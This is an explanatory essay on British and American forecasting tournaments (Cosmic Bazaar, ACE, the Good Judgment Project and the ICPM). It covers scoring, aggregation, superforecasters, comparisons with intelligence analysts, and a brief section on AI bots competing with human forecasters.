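# Cosmic Bazaar and the American forecasting programmes that preceded it

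## The four programmes and how they collect and score forecasts

Cosmic Bazaar is a forecasting tournament that the British government opened in April 2020. In such a tournament, people give probabilities for events whose outcomes will later become known, and the organisers rank them by accuracy. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and intelligence staff logging on to a website to estimate, for instance, the chance that China will invade Taiwan by a particular date. They may use only public information. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) runs the tournament, according to INFER (2023), an American forecasting platform that has worked with it. PHIA oversees professional standards for Britain's intelligence analysts and sits within the Joint Intelligence Organisation,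 which writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council.

The Economist also reported that an American research programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), and others like it had inspired Cosmic Bazaar. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid for ACE from 2010 to 2015 and set it up as a contest between research teams. The Good Judgment Project (GJP), a university team, won the contest. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) was a separate programme, open only to people with access to the American agencies' classified network. In all four programmes, someone writes a question, forecasters answer it with a number, and the organisers check that number against what happened.

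### Questions that can be scored

A forecast can be scored only if people who disagreed beforehand can agree afterwards on whether the event happened. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”*, ARLIS, the University of Maryland laboratory that ran INFER, gives the example of a pundit who predicts a cold war between the United States and China. This can't be scored because the prediction doesn't define a cold war or include a date by which it must begin.

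A scorable question defines the event, sets a deadline and names the source that will decide the outcome. For "Will North Korea test a nuclear weapon by 31 December?", the question writer has to decide whether a failed detonation counts, and whose announcement is final if seismologists record a tremor but North Korea denies a test. IARPA's call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), required each team to nominate 50 questions at a time, with references for verifying them. Its samples included yes-or-no questions (will Country X default on its sovereign debt in 2011?), dates (when will Country X next hold parliamentary elections?) and quantities (how many cell phones will be in use worldwide by the end of 2011?). Some were conditional (if Country X defaults, what will eurozone growth be the year after?) and could be scored only if the condition was met.

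Precise questions are narrow, but officials tend to worry about broad issues, so organisers usually break a broad issue into smaller questions. ARLIS gives the example of an oil and gas firm that wants to know how green trends will affect its business. The organisers first identify the most important factors, such as regulation or the uptake of electric cars, then look for observable signals of each factor and write a question about each signal. The answers are relevant to the firm's original question only to the extent that the organisers chose the right signals, and no accuracy score measures that choice.

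### How a forecast enters a poll and a market

In a prediction poll, each forecaster states a probability directly, and a formula combines the answers into one probability, a process called aggregation. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* gives the example of a GJP volunteer answering that there is a 75% chance of yes and a 25% chance of no. The simplest way to aggregate such answers is to take the average. ARLIS imagines three people who put the chance of a cancelled 2022 Olympics at 80%, 65% and 90%, which averages to 78%. Forecasters can revise their answers whenever they like. If the third person reads something reassuring and drops to 60%, the average immediately falls to 68%. Poll organisers typically also ask for a written rationale, so that readers can see why the forecast changed.

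A prediction market gets its probability from trading. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes a contract that pays $1.00 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a set date and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at $0.60, the market's estimate is roughly 60%. A trader who thinks the chance is 75% expects to gain an average of 15 cents on each contract she buys at that price, and her buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% sells and pushes it down. Neither trader states a probability, and each stops trading when the price reaches his or her own estimate, or sooner if the money runs out or the risk becomes uncomfortable.

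Traders in a market gain influence by staking more money, which can make the forecast better or worse depending on whether the heaviest bettors are well informed or merely bold. In a poll, the organisers set the weights and can base them on each person's record. Markets also reward trading skill, which has little to do with foreseeing events. Someone who buys at $0.60 on a rumour and sells at $0.70 the next morning makes a profit whether or not North Korea carries out a test. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) recommended polls to the American government partly for this reason, and partly because analysts and policymakers find polls easier to understand.

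### The Brier score

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than that.

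Some GJP papers report the sum of the squared gaps for both possible answers, yes and no, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. An 80% forecast then scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it does not, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. The ranking of forecasters stays the same, but a GJP score of 0.30 on the doubled scale is the same performance as 0.15 on the ordinary one, so comparing published figures requires checking which scale each uses.

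Because the score squares the gap, forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when she reports what she believes. If she believes 80% and says so, she can expect to score 0.16; if she rounds up to certainty, she can expect 0.20. IARPA excluded from ACE any approach that encouraged strategic misreporting. The incentive to report honestly applies to people who want a low average score, but not to those who want above all to come first in a ranking, because over a handful of questions a lucky exaggerator will beat an honest forecaster.

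Since 2015, American analytic standards have defined "likely" as 55% to 80%, a range that Ciocca and colleagues consider too wide. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 55% scores 0.20, so the same word covers a fivefold difference in score.

Calibration is a narrower idea. It is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose there are a hundred questions, and half the events happen. A forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but her answers don't show which events are more likely. Another gives 90% to fifty of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other fifty, of which five happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he gets a better score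 of 0.09 because he has separated the probable events from the improbable ones.

Most geopolitical questions stay open for weeks or months while forecasts change, so the organisers must also decide which forecast to score. IARPA averaged accuracy over the whole time a question was open. Suppose a team forecasts 50% for the first 60 days of a 100-day question and 90% for the rest, and the event happens. Its score is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.15. If it had forecast 90% from the first day, it would have scored 0.01. Under this rule a team gains little from becoming confident in the last week, when the outcome is obvious.

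### ACE and the Good Judgment Project

At a briefing for prospective applicants in May 2010, IARPA's Jason Matheny described the practice that ACE was meant to improve on. Intelligence forecasts were typically qualitative and came from individual analysts or small groups whose disagreements were generally not quantified (Matheny, 2010, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*). The formal call, issued on 30 June, cited research in which mathematically combining many independent judgments consistently beat both single experts and groups of experts who discussed a problem together. Two simple methods of combining judgments, the unweighted average and the conventional prediction market, had proved hard to improve on. IARPA wanted teams to improve on them by using data about the forecasters, such as past performance or cognitive style, to decide whose judgment should count for more. The teams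 also had to find ways to present the results to readers without statistical training.

IARPA planned to give every team in the contest the same questions, about a hundred a year, on politics, military affairs, economics, science and society. Each team recruited hundreds or thousands of its own volunteers and had to make sure that none of them joined another team in the programme. The questions were unclassified and the volunteers needed no security clearance, but IARPA wanted them to be about as varied in age, education and training as the analysts of the 16 American intelligence agencies. Teams could not pay volunteers for accuracy, but they could offer certificates, medals or pins, and modest compensation for time.

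IARPA had the government's own evaluators recruit a separate crowd and used the simple average of that crowd's forecasts as the benchmark. Teams were to beat that average by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third. If the benchmark scored 0.20, a team had to score 0.16 in the first year, 0.13 in the second and 0.10 in the third. IARPA warned that it would drop teams that offered only minor improvements. In the fourth year, it planned to have intelligence analysts make forecasts using the teams' software.

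Each team chose how to question its volunteers, score them, give them feedback and combine their answers. The contest therefore compared whole systems, and a win alone was not enough to tell which part of a system had produced it. The systems differed a good deal. Sources and Methods, a blog by one of the participants, counted five ACE projects, including DAGGRE, a prediction market based at George Mason University. IARPA had ruled out only conventional markets, so ACE was never purely a polling programme.

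Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the GJP. *Forecasting Tournaments*, a journal article about the contest, names the GJP as the winner. The team trained its volunteers, put many of them into groups and gave extra weight to the best forecasters. It relied mainly on polls but also ran prediction markets. Its participants made millions of forecasts over the four years of competition, and IARPA (2017) later made them public.

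### The Intelligence Community Prediction Market

The ICPM also began in 2010 and also involved IARPA, which helps to explain why people confuse it with ACE. IARPA founded it with the office for analytic integrity and standards under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. The Pentagon had earlier planned a market of this kind, the Policy Analysis Market, for trading futures on geopolitical events, but cancelled it in 2003 after a public outcry over betting on national security.

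The ICPM ran on the intelligence agencies' classified network, and its traders used points instead of money. Samotin and colleagues explain that this was to avoid conflicts of interest. Traders might hold secret information about an event or have some power to influence it. The ICPM otherwise resembled an ordinary prediction market. Samotin and colleagues count about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020, an average of about 44 each.

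Accounts differ on who could trade. Mandel (2019), in the commentary *Too soon to tell…*, describes a network that only American government intelligence analysts could access, whereas Ciocca and colleagues say the market admitted government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance. On either account, the ICPM's crowd, unlike ACE's, worked in or for the government and could consult classified material. Any comparison of the market with the GJP therefore reflects differences in people and information, as well as the difference between a market and a poll.

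### The four efforts compared

Cosmic Bazaar is a poll in which participants enter probabilities and rationales. Its forecasters are mostly government people, as the ICPM's were, but they work from public sources, as the GJP's volunteers did. Ciocca and colleagues class it as "open source" because of the information it uses, but members of the British public cannot sign up.

| | Years | Owner | Who could take part | Classified or open | Poll or market |
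|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 2010–2015 | IARPA | Volunteers whom the competing teams recruited | Open | Each team chose; both kinds |
| GJP (a team within ACE) | 2011–2015 | University team under Mellers and Tetlock, with IARPA funding | Volunteers from the public | Open | Mainly poll, some markets |
| ICPM (separate from ACE) | 2010–2020 | IARPA and the Director of National Intelligence's standards office | American intelligence analysts; by one account, other cleared staff and contractors too | Classified | Market, in points |
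| Cosmic Bazaar | From April 2020 | PHIA | British officials and participants from several allied countries | Public information, restricted membership | Poll |

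## How the Good Judgment Project made a crowd more accurate

The GJP first tried to improve its forecasters, through training, teamwork and selection, and then the formula that combined their answers. It had enough volunteers to assign them at random to different conditions, so its researchers could estimate how much training or teamwork improved accuracy. Their papers use the doubled Brier scale, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

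### Training and teamwork

The first season ran from September 2011 to April 2012 and began with 1,593 volunteers in prediction polls and 653 in a prediction market. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the GJP randomly divided the poll volunteers into nine groups of about 177. Some groups had no training, while others took a course of about 45 minutes on either constructing scenarios or probability. The probability course taught forecasters to start from a comparison class, a set of similar past events. If a question asked whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill someone within four months, a forecaster would first look up how often that had happened in earlier four-month periods. The course also covered averaging estimates from different sources and common errors such as overconfidence.

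Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, measured the effect of probability training over all four seasons among people who attempted more than 30 questions. In the first season, 152 untrained forecasters had an average score of 0.42 and 119 trained forecasters averaged 0.38, an improvement of 10%. The gain was 12% in the second season, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The gains were modest, but they lasted a whole season after less than an hour of study. Trained forecasters also made more forecasts per question in the first season (1.58, compared with 1.35 for untrained forecasters), and Chang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to this additional updating. Mellers and colleagues still found a benefit from training after allowing for how early and how often people forecast.

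It is harder to tell which lessons mattered. In the fourth season, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes was linked to significantly better accuracy. Political science principles, such as identifying a country's power brokers and what they want, showed no such link. But forecasters chose which principles to apply, so the result may reflect more careful forecasters using comparison classes more often.

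The GJP also varied how people worked. Some forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25, where they shared evidence and criticised each other's reasoning. The teams did better, even though discussion can lead team members to make the same error, while the errors of people who work separately tend to cancel out in an average. In the second season, for forecasts made midway through a question, untrained people working alone averaged 0.39, untrained team members 0.32 and trained team members 0.28. Team members had also been taught how to explain forecasts and give useful criticism, so the experiment does not separate the effects of discussion and instruction.

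*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that teams had an advantage in all four seasons. Teams were 23% more accurate than individuals but only about 10% more accurate than the combined forecast of a crowd, according to figures from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* quoted in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). The second gap is smaller because averaging already removes much of the error that individuals make, which leaves less for teamwork to correct.

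Trained teams could still do badly on a single question. In September 2011 the GJP asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their forecasts as the deadline approached. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, equivalent to a steady forecast of about 15%. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31.

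### Superforecasters

After the first season, the GJP took the five best performers from each of its twelve conditions, roughly the top 2% of participants, and put these 60 people, whom it called superforecasters, into five teams of 12. In the second season they averaged 0.25 in the first week of a question, 0.19 in the middle and 0.07 in the last week. Ordinary teams with probability training averaged 0.40, 0.28 and 0.16.

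In any large contest, some people finish near the top through luck, and their scores tend to fall back towards the average in the next one. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this drop in the superforecasters' second season, and a later GJP paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that the group kept its lead two years in a row.

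Individual rankings were less stable than the group's average. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, and that the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in consecutive years was 0.65. With that correlation, one would expect top performers to keep about two-thirds of their lead if nothing else had changed. The superforecasters as a group kept all of it, which suggests that something about their new circumstances helped them keep the rest.

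Superforecasters worked harder than members of ordinary teams, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6. Mellers and colleagues (2019) name frequent updating as the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of 743 GJP participants and 199 events, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy.

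The effect of the elite teams is harder to isolate, because the GJP put its top performers together and did not keep a comparable group in ordinary teams. It also told the top performers that they were exceptional. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock and his co-authors said they still hoped to test how ordinary forecasters would do with a flattering label and how superforecasters would do without theirs.

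In the fourth season, 122 superforecasters traded individually in a prediction market instead of joining a team, and 82 of them had come straight from ordinary markets. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that this elite market scored 0.173, better than the 0.215 of an ordinary market with more than three times as many traders. The superforecasters' advantage therefore did not depend entirely on working together. Elite teams may still have improved accuracy, since in the third season their returning members scored about 0.025 better than people newly promoted from solo polls, though the returning members also had more practice. The GJP concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and its experiments do not allow a more exact division.

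### Combining the forecasts

The GJP combined its forecasts in four steps. The settings changed from year to year. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) describes settings that show how the method works.

The organisers first kept only the newest 20% of forecasts on each question. They then gave each forecaster a weight between 0.1 and 1 according to past accuracy and raised it to the fourth power, so someone whose initial weight was half that of the top forecaster ended up with one-sixteenth as much influence. Third, they took the weighted average.

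The last step, extremizing, moved that average away from 50%. If the average is p, the extremized forecast is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose three equally weighted forecasters say 70%, 75% and 80%. Their average is 75%. With a = 2, the formula gives 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625), which is 90%. An average of 25% would become 10%, and 50% would stay where it was. With a = 1 the formula changes nothing.

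The adjustment makes sense if the three forecasters know different things, even though none of them went above 80%. Suppose two people would each say 50% without any evidence. Each then learns a separate, independent fact that moves the odds to three to one in favour, so each says 75%. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, get nine to one and say 90%. The average of 75% is too cautious because each person allowed for what they didn't know, some of which the other person knew. If both had learned the same fact, however, the right answer would be 75%, and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident.

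*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, a 2014 paper by GJP researchers, adds a reason unrelated to evidence. Because probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, a forecaster can be at most five points too high when the right answer is 95%, but much further too low, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Using the median avoids this problem, but it doesn't correct the excess caution of people who each hold part of the evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, built a model in which the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

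The organisers therefore had to estimate a from earlier seasons. For traders who reported their beliefs individually, Dana and colleagues used 2. For team polls in the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones, which would turn an average of 75% into 84% and 81%. These values were probably lower partly because team members had already shared much of their evidence. Choosing the wrong value for a can make scores considerably worse. Moving from 75% to 90% improves the score from 0.125 to 0.02 if the event happens, but worsens it from 1.125 to 1.62 if it doesn't. The move improves the average score only if such events happen more than 82.5% of the time.

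Dana and colleagues tested the steps on 113 questions from the third season:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Newest 20% only | 0.249 |
| With weights for past accuracy added | 0.217 |
| With extremizing added | 0.210 |

The full procedure cut the error by about 26%. Most of the gain came from ignoring stale forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters with good records. Extremizing, the best-known step, contributed the least, though its share might have been larger if the researchers had added the steps in a different order.

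### The margin over rival teams

In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock and his co-authors report that the GJP's best algorithms beat the other ACE teams by 40% and the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 60%. The control group consisted of untrained GJP volunteers who worked alone. The algorithms put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

Tetlock's book, as quoted by Kokotajlo, gives slightly different figures, with the GJP beating the "official control group" by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and its university rivals by between 30% and 70%. Both sets of figures are well above IARPA's targets for those two years. However, the simple average was easy to beat. Dropping old forecasts was enough to improve on it by 12% in the data that Dana and colleagues analysed.

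The comparison with rival teams covers only half of the competition. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year. The GJP took in forecasters from the other teams at the start of the third season, and from then on competed against control groups and benchmarks.

Tetlock and his co-authors divided the credit roughly as follows: 10% from recruiting and keeping better forecasters, 10% from training, 10% from teams and markets, and 35% from better aggregation. These figures cannot be added together because each has its own baseline. The recruitment figure compares GJP volunteers with those in other programmes, the training figure compares trained with untrained people, and the aggregation figure compares the algorithm with an unweighted average.

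### Polls, markets and the size of the crowd

The GJP ran polls and markets side by side, and their relative accuracy depended on the kind of market. In its early markets, someone who wanted to buy a contract needed another person willing to sell at an acceptable price. Atanasov and colleagues recount that their 2017 comparison found team polls significantly more accurate than these markets. The polls' advantage was greatest when the outcome was months away and disappeared in the last few weeks.

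Polls and markets usually attract different people, which weakens comparisons between them. Dana and colleagues avoided this problem by studying 535 volunteers whom the GJP had randomly assigned to a market and who had to state their own probability before placing each order. The same people, looking at the same prices, produced both a market forecast and a poll forecast. Market prices scored 0.227 and the fully processed stated probabilities 0.210, a difference that could be due to chance. A plain average of the two forecasts was significantly better than prices alone, so traders evidently knew things that their trades did not bring into the price.

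A different market design closed much of the gap. In the third season, the GJP randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either the older kind of market or one with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. In the automated market, buying 100 shares at an opening price of $50 raised the price to $59.87. Over 147 questions, the automated market scored 0.211 and the older kind 0.245. The older design did worst on questions with few traders, where a person with useful information might find nobody to trade with.

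In the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues compared automated markets with team polls, using both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, on 136 questions:

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Automated market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Using superforecasters instead of ordinary forecasters cut the error by about 21%. Using a poll instead of a market made no statistically significant difference. Extremizing the superforecasters' market prices by the same amount as their poll forecasts would have lowered the market's score to 0.161. The superforecasters were not randomly assigned to the market or the poll, so the comparison between their two systems is less reliable than the comparison between the ordinary groups.

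Selecting elite forecasters also improved accuracy more than the algorithm did. A simple average of the elite forecasters' predictions scored 0.166, better than the 0.203 that the full algorithm achieved with ordinary forecasters. The researchers then sampled ten pairs of elite teams, each pair totalling 24 to 28 people, and every pair was more accurate than the entire ordinary crowd.

Finding those people took a large crowd. If organisers have the resources, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise them to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that will be settled within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2%. In an organisation with 300 forecasters, the top 2% would be six people.

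### Elite forecasters and AI

By the spring of 2026, AI forecasters were nearly as accurate as at least one elite human team. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots built on language models answer some of the same questions as a team of its best human forecasters, known as Pros. The bots cannot see the Pros' answers. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes each team's median forecast, without weighting or extremizing.

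It then compares the teams on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the humans did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.0 over 93 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −28.6 to −11.4. In the January to April 2026 tournament, a team of ten leading bots scored −1.25 over 99 questions. The interval, from −4.9 to 2.4, included zero, so the humans' lead could have been chance. The Pros were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

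The Pros are not the GJP's superforecasters, and the questions covered much more than geopolitics, including how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The tournament's AI models included OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Developers have since released stronger models, so the spring result probably understates what bots could do by the end of 2026.

Individual humans kept a clearer lead in that tournament, where nine of the ten Pros outranked every bot. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots did better, at about −2. Bots added beyond the tenth were weaker forecasters, and the team's accuracy declined.

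## Whether the crowds beat intelligence analysts

The GJP's best-known claim, in its usual version, is that superforecasters were over 30% more accurate than American intelligence analysts who forecast the same events with access to classified material. Karvetski (2021) states it this way in *Superforecasters*, written for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the GJP. Two of the company's senior staff, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, have since said that it has no data comparing superforecasters directly with analysts. The GJP did beat the ICPM by about that margin, but with a poll that included many ordinary volunteers.

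### Where the 30% came from

On 1 November 2013 David Ignatius, citing an unnamed participant in the project, wrote in the Washington Post that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. Later writers usually cite an unpublished paper by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues, *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market*. It covers 139 questions that ran from the autumn of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. Fewer than a fifth had closed when Ignatius's article appeared, so he cannot have seen the full results. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wonder whether he saw figures from the previous season.

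Goldstein and colleagues compared the ICPM's prices with GJP forecasts on the same 139 questions. The ICPM had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the GJP's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% less error when calculated from unrounded scores. That method was a version of the GJP's weighted and extremized poll that also weighted people by their expertise and psychological test results. Goldstein and colleagues chose it after seeing how the GJP's methods had performed, which tends to overstate the best method's accuracy. However, several other GJP methods came within 2% of it, so this choice explains little of the gap.

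The poll mixed regular forecasters with superforecasters, and the study had no separate pool of superforecasters. A 2017 article by GJP researchers nevertheless cited the study as showing that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by roughly 30%.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer an indirect comparison. They found no statistically significant difference in the fourth season between a market of superforecasters and the polling method that had beaten the ICPM a year earlier. This suggests that a superforecaster market would have beaten the ICPM too. But the two results come from different years and different questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two methods were equally accurate.

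### A poll against a market

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, raised a more basic objection in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The volunteers' forecasts came from a poll with a sophisticated weighting formula, while the analysts' came from the ICPM, a thinly traded market. Leech and Yagudin found that the GJP's own prediction market had done about as well as the ICPM. The simple average of the GJP's forecasts was notably worse than the ICPM. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), published by IFP, they put the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

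A remark by Tetlock also suggests that the GJP's own market was about as accurate as the analysts' market, even though only the analysts had access to secrets. Kokotajlo quotes him as saying that the GJP beat the analysts' market by 25% or 30%, about the margin by which superforecasters were beating the GJP's own market.

Leech and Yagudin infer that the analysts would have closed much of the gap if someone had polled them and combined their answers using the GJP's formula. This is plausible, but the formula probably accounts for only part of the gap. When Dana and colleagues obtained a market price and a processed poll from the same GJP traders, the poll had only about 7% less error. On Goldstein's questions, the GJP's best poll had about 27% less error than its market. That poll also drew on better forecasters, since it included superforecasters and the GJP had not yet given them a market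 of their own.

The scoring may also have helped the GJP. Its poll participants earned credit for their average daily Brier score, the measure that Goldstein and colleagues used, whereas ICPM traders earned points under a different rule. Leech and Yagudin note that the daily average rewards exaggeration when a question can close early. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening on the first day of a two-day question and no chance on the second. If it happens, the question closes and only the first day's forecast counts. If it doesn't, the forecaster can say 0% on the second day and halve her average error. Her best first-day forecast is therefore 67%, even though she believes the chance is 50%.

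Readers of the 2022 review suggested other explanations. Tim Oliver, whose challenge led Leech and Yagudin to stop describing the winning poll as superforecasters, pointed out that GJP volunteers received $150 gift cards for a year's work and that nobody had separated the effect of payment from that of the formula. Christian Ruhl questioned whether the ICPM measured expertise at all, since analysts specialise and an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble. He also cited experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information, which could make a crowd with access to classified information less accurate.

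Secret information does sometimes help, and IFP gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. American intelligence called the risk "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high", while Metaculus users did not put it above 50% until mid-February. One case can't settle the general question, but it is a reason not to treat the two markets' similar scores as proof that secrets are worthless.

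### Written reports against the market

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) itself pooled the forecasts of a crowd, while intelligence analysts do most of their work in written reports. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the market with 41 such reports published between October 2012 and May 2014, each giving the consensus of experts from several agencies.

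The reports contained few numbers, so the researchers had to convert words into probabilities. They turned passages into 99 questions and posted them on the ICPM. In an invented example, a report warns that Group 1 "might seek to confront" Group 2's militia, which could lead to widespread fighting. The matching question is whether a clash will kill at least 100 people in a week before 1 January 2014. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and stated the probability that each report implied. Most questions had only two or three readers. The researchers compared these figures with the market price on the day each reader answered.

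The reports, as readers interpreted them, were off by an average of 0.416 and the market by 0.302, a lead of 0.114 for the market. Some of that lead could have come from fresher news, because the questions went up on the market between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But news alone doesn't explain the result. The market's lead was largest, at 0.170, when the delay was 35 days or less, and was only 0.017 when the delay was more than 50 days. Readers who took later events into account still had an error of 0.394.

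The readers had also given their own probabilities, before and after reading each report. Mandel used these to reanalyse the data with ordinary Brier scores:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| ICPM price | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading | 0.194 |
| Report as read | 0.252 |
| Report as read, allowing for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view after reading | 0.150 |

Before reading the reports, the five analysts, each working alone, were about as accurate as a market with thousands of participants. After reading them, they were more accurate than the market, but the difference was not statistically significant by conventional standards. Mandel doubted that the analysts could set aside the probabilities they had just written down and judge only what the reports implied. Analysts whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate probabilities from the reports,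 with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. He thought the study had therefore compared the market with five outside analysts rather than with the reports themselves.

*A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* argues that some correlation between readers' own views and their interpretations of a report was inevitable, even without bias. If someone guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a forecast from a weather website, the two sets of numbers will be similar because summer is warmer than winter, even though the guesses didn't bias the copying. To measure bias, the two researchers also compared each reader's interpretation with other readers' views, which could not have influenced it. Interpretations had a correlation of 0.43 with the reader's own views and 0.26 with other readers' views. The difference between the squares of those figures is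 about 0.12, which matches the researchers' rough estimate that bias explains 12% of the variation in interpretations.

Lehner and Stastny also argued that a report need not contain a hidden "correct" probability. Its authors may have meant no more than "fair chance" when they wrote it, and how people understand the phrase is what matters to a policymaker.

The reply is convincing on the amount of bias, although it relies on five readers whose individual correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.73. It does not explain why the readers' unaided guesses matched the market, a result that undermines the claim that the market won because it combined many opinions. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that market prices were more accurate than the probabilities experienced analysts took from the reports. Readers' interpretation of the reports may account for much of the lost accuracy. On 22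 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points.

The market's score was not impressive either. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, and a forecaster who knew that rate and gave every question 18% would have scored about 0.15. Both methods overestimated how often the events would happen. The market gave 35 events a probability between 20% and 40%, and only four of them happened. However, the comparison used early market forecasts, usually from within a month of a question's posting, and the questions stayed open for several months to a year.

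The reports were still useful, even when readers rejected the forecasts they implied. In 37 cases, readers moved their own probability away from the one they thought the report implied, and in 32 of those they became more accurate. One reader started at 60%, judged that the report implied 75%, and moved down to 25%. Stastny and Lehner suggest that these readers learned from the report's account of causes but rejected its conclusion.

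Mandel proposed a cleaner test, in which researchers would give the same questions to the ICPM and to analysts working in the conventional way, alone or in small teams. Some analysts would answer in the seven standard American probability phrases, which the researchers would convert to numbers using either the midpoint of each official range or the values that analysts or readers attach to the phrase. Others would give numbers from the start. Comparing the two groups of analysts would show any accuracy lost by using phrases instead of numbers, and comparing the second group with the ICPM would show any benefit from the crowd.

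Further trials would have to account for differences in working conditions. ICPM traders chose their questions, updated when they liked and learned how they had scored, while conventional analysts get assignments and deadlines. The ICPM lost its funding the year after Mandel's proposal.

### How accurate ordinary analysis can be

A Canadian study suggests that conventional analysts can forecast well when they use numbers. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. Its analysts gave their judgments probabilities on a nine-point scale, so "very unlikely" might mean a 1 in 10 chance. The forecasts fell on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases and had an average Brier score of 0.074.

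Mandel and Barnes broke that score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Variance is the score a forecaster would get by using the average rate of occurrence as the probability of every event. Discrimination measures how well the analysts separated events that happened from those that didn't. The analysts' knowledge removed about three-quarters of the error that forecasting the average rate every time would have left.

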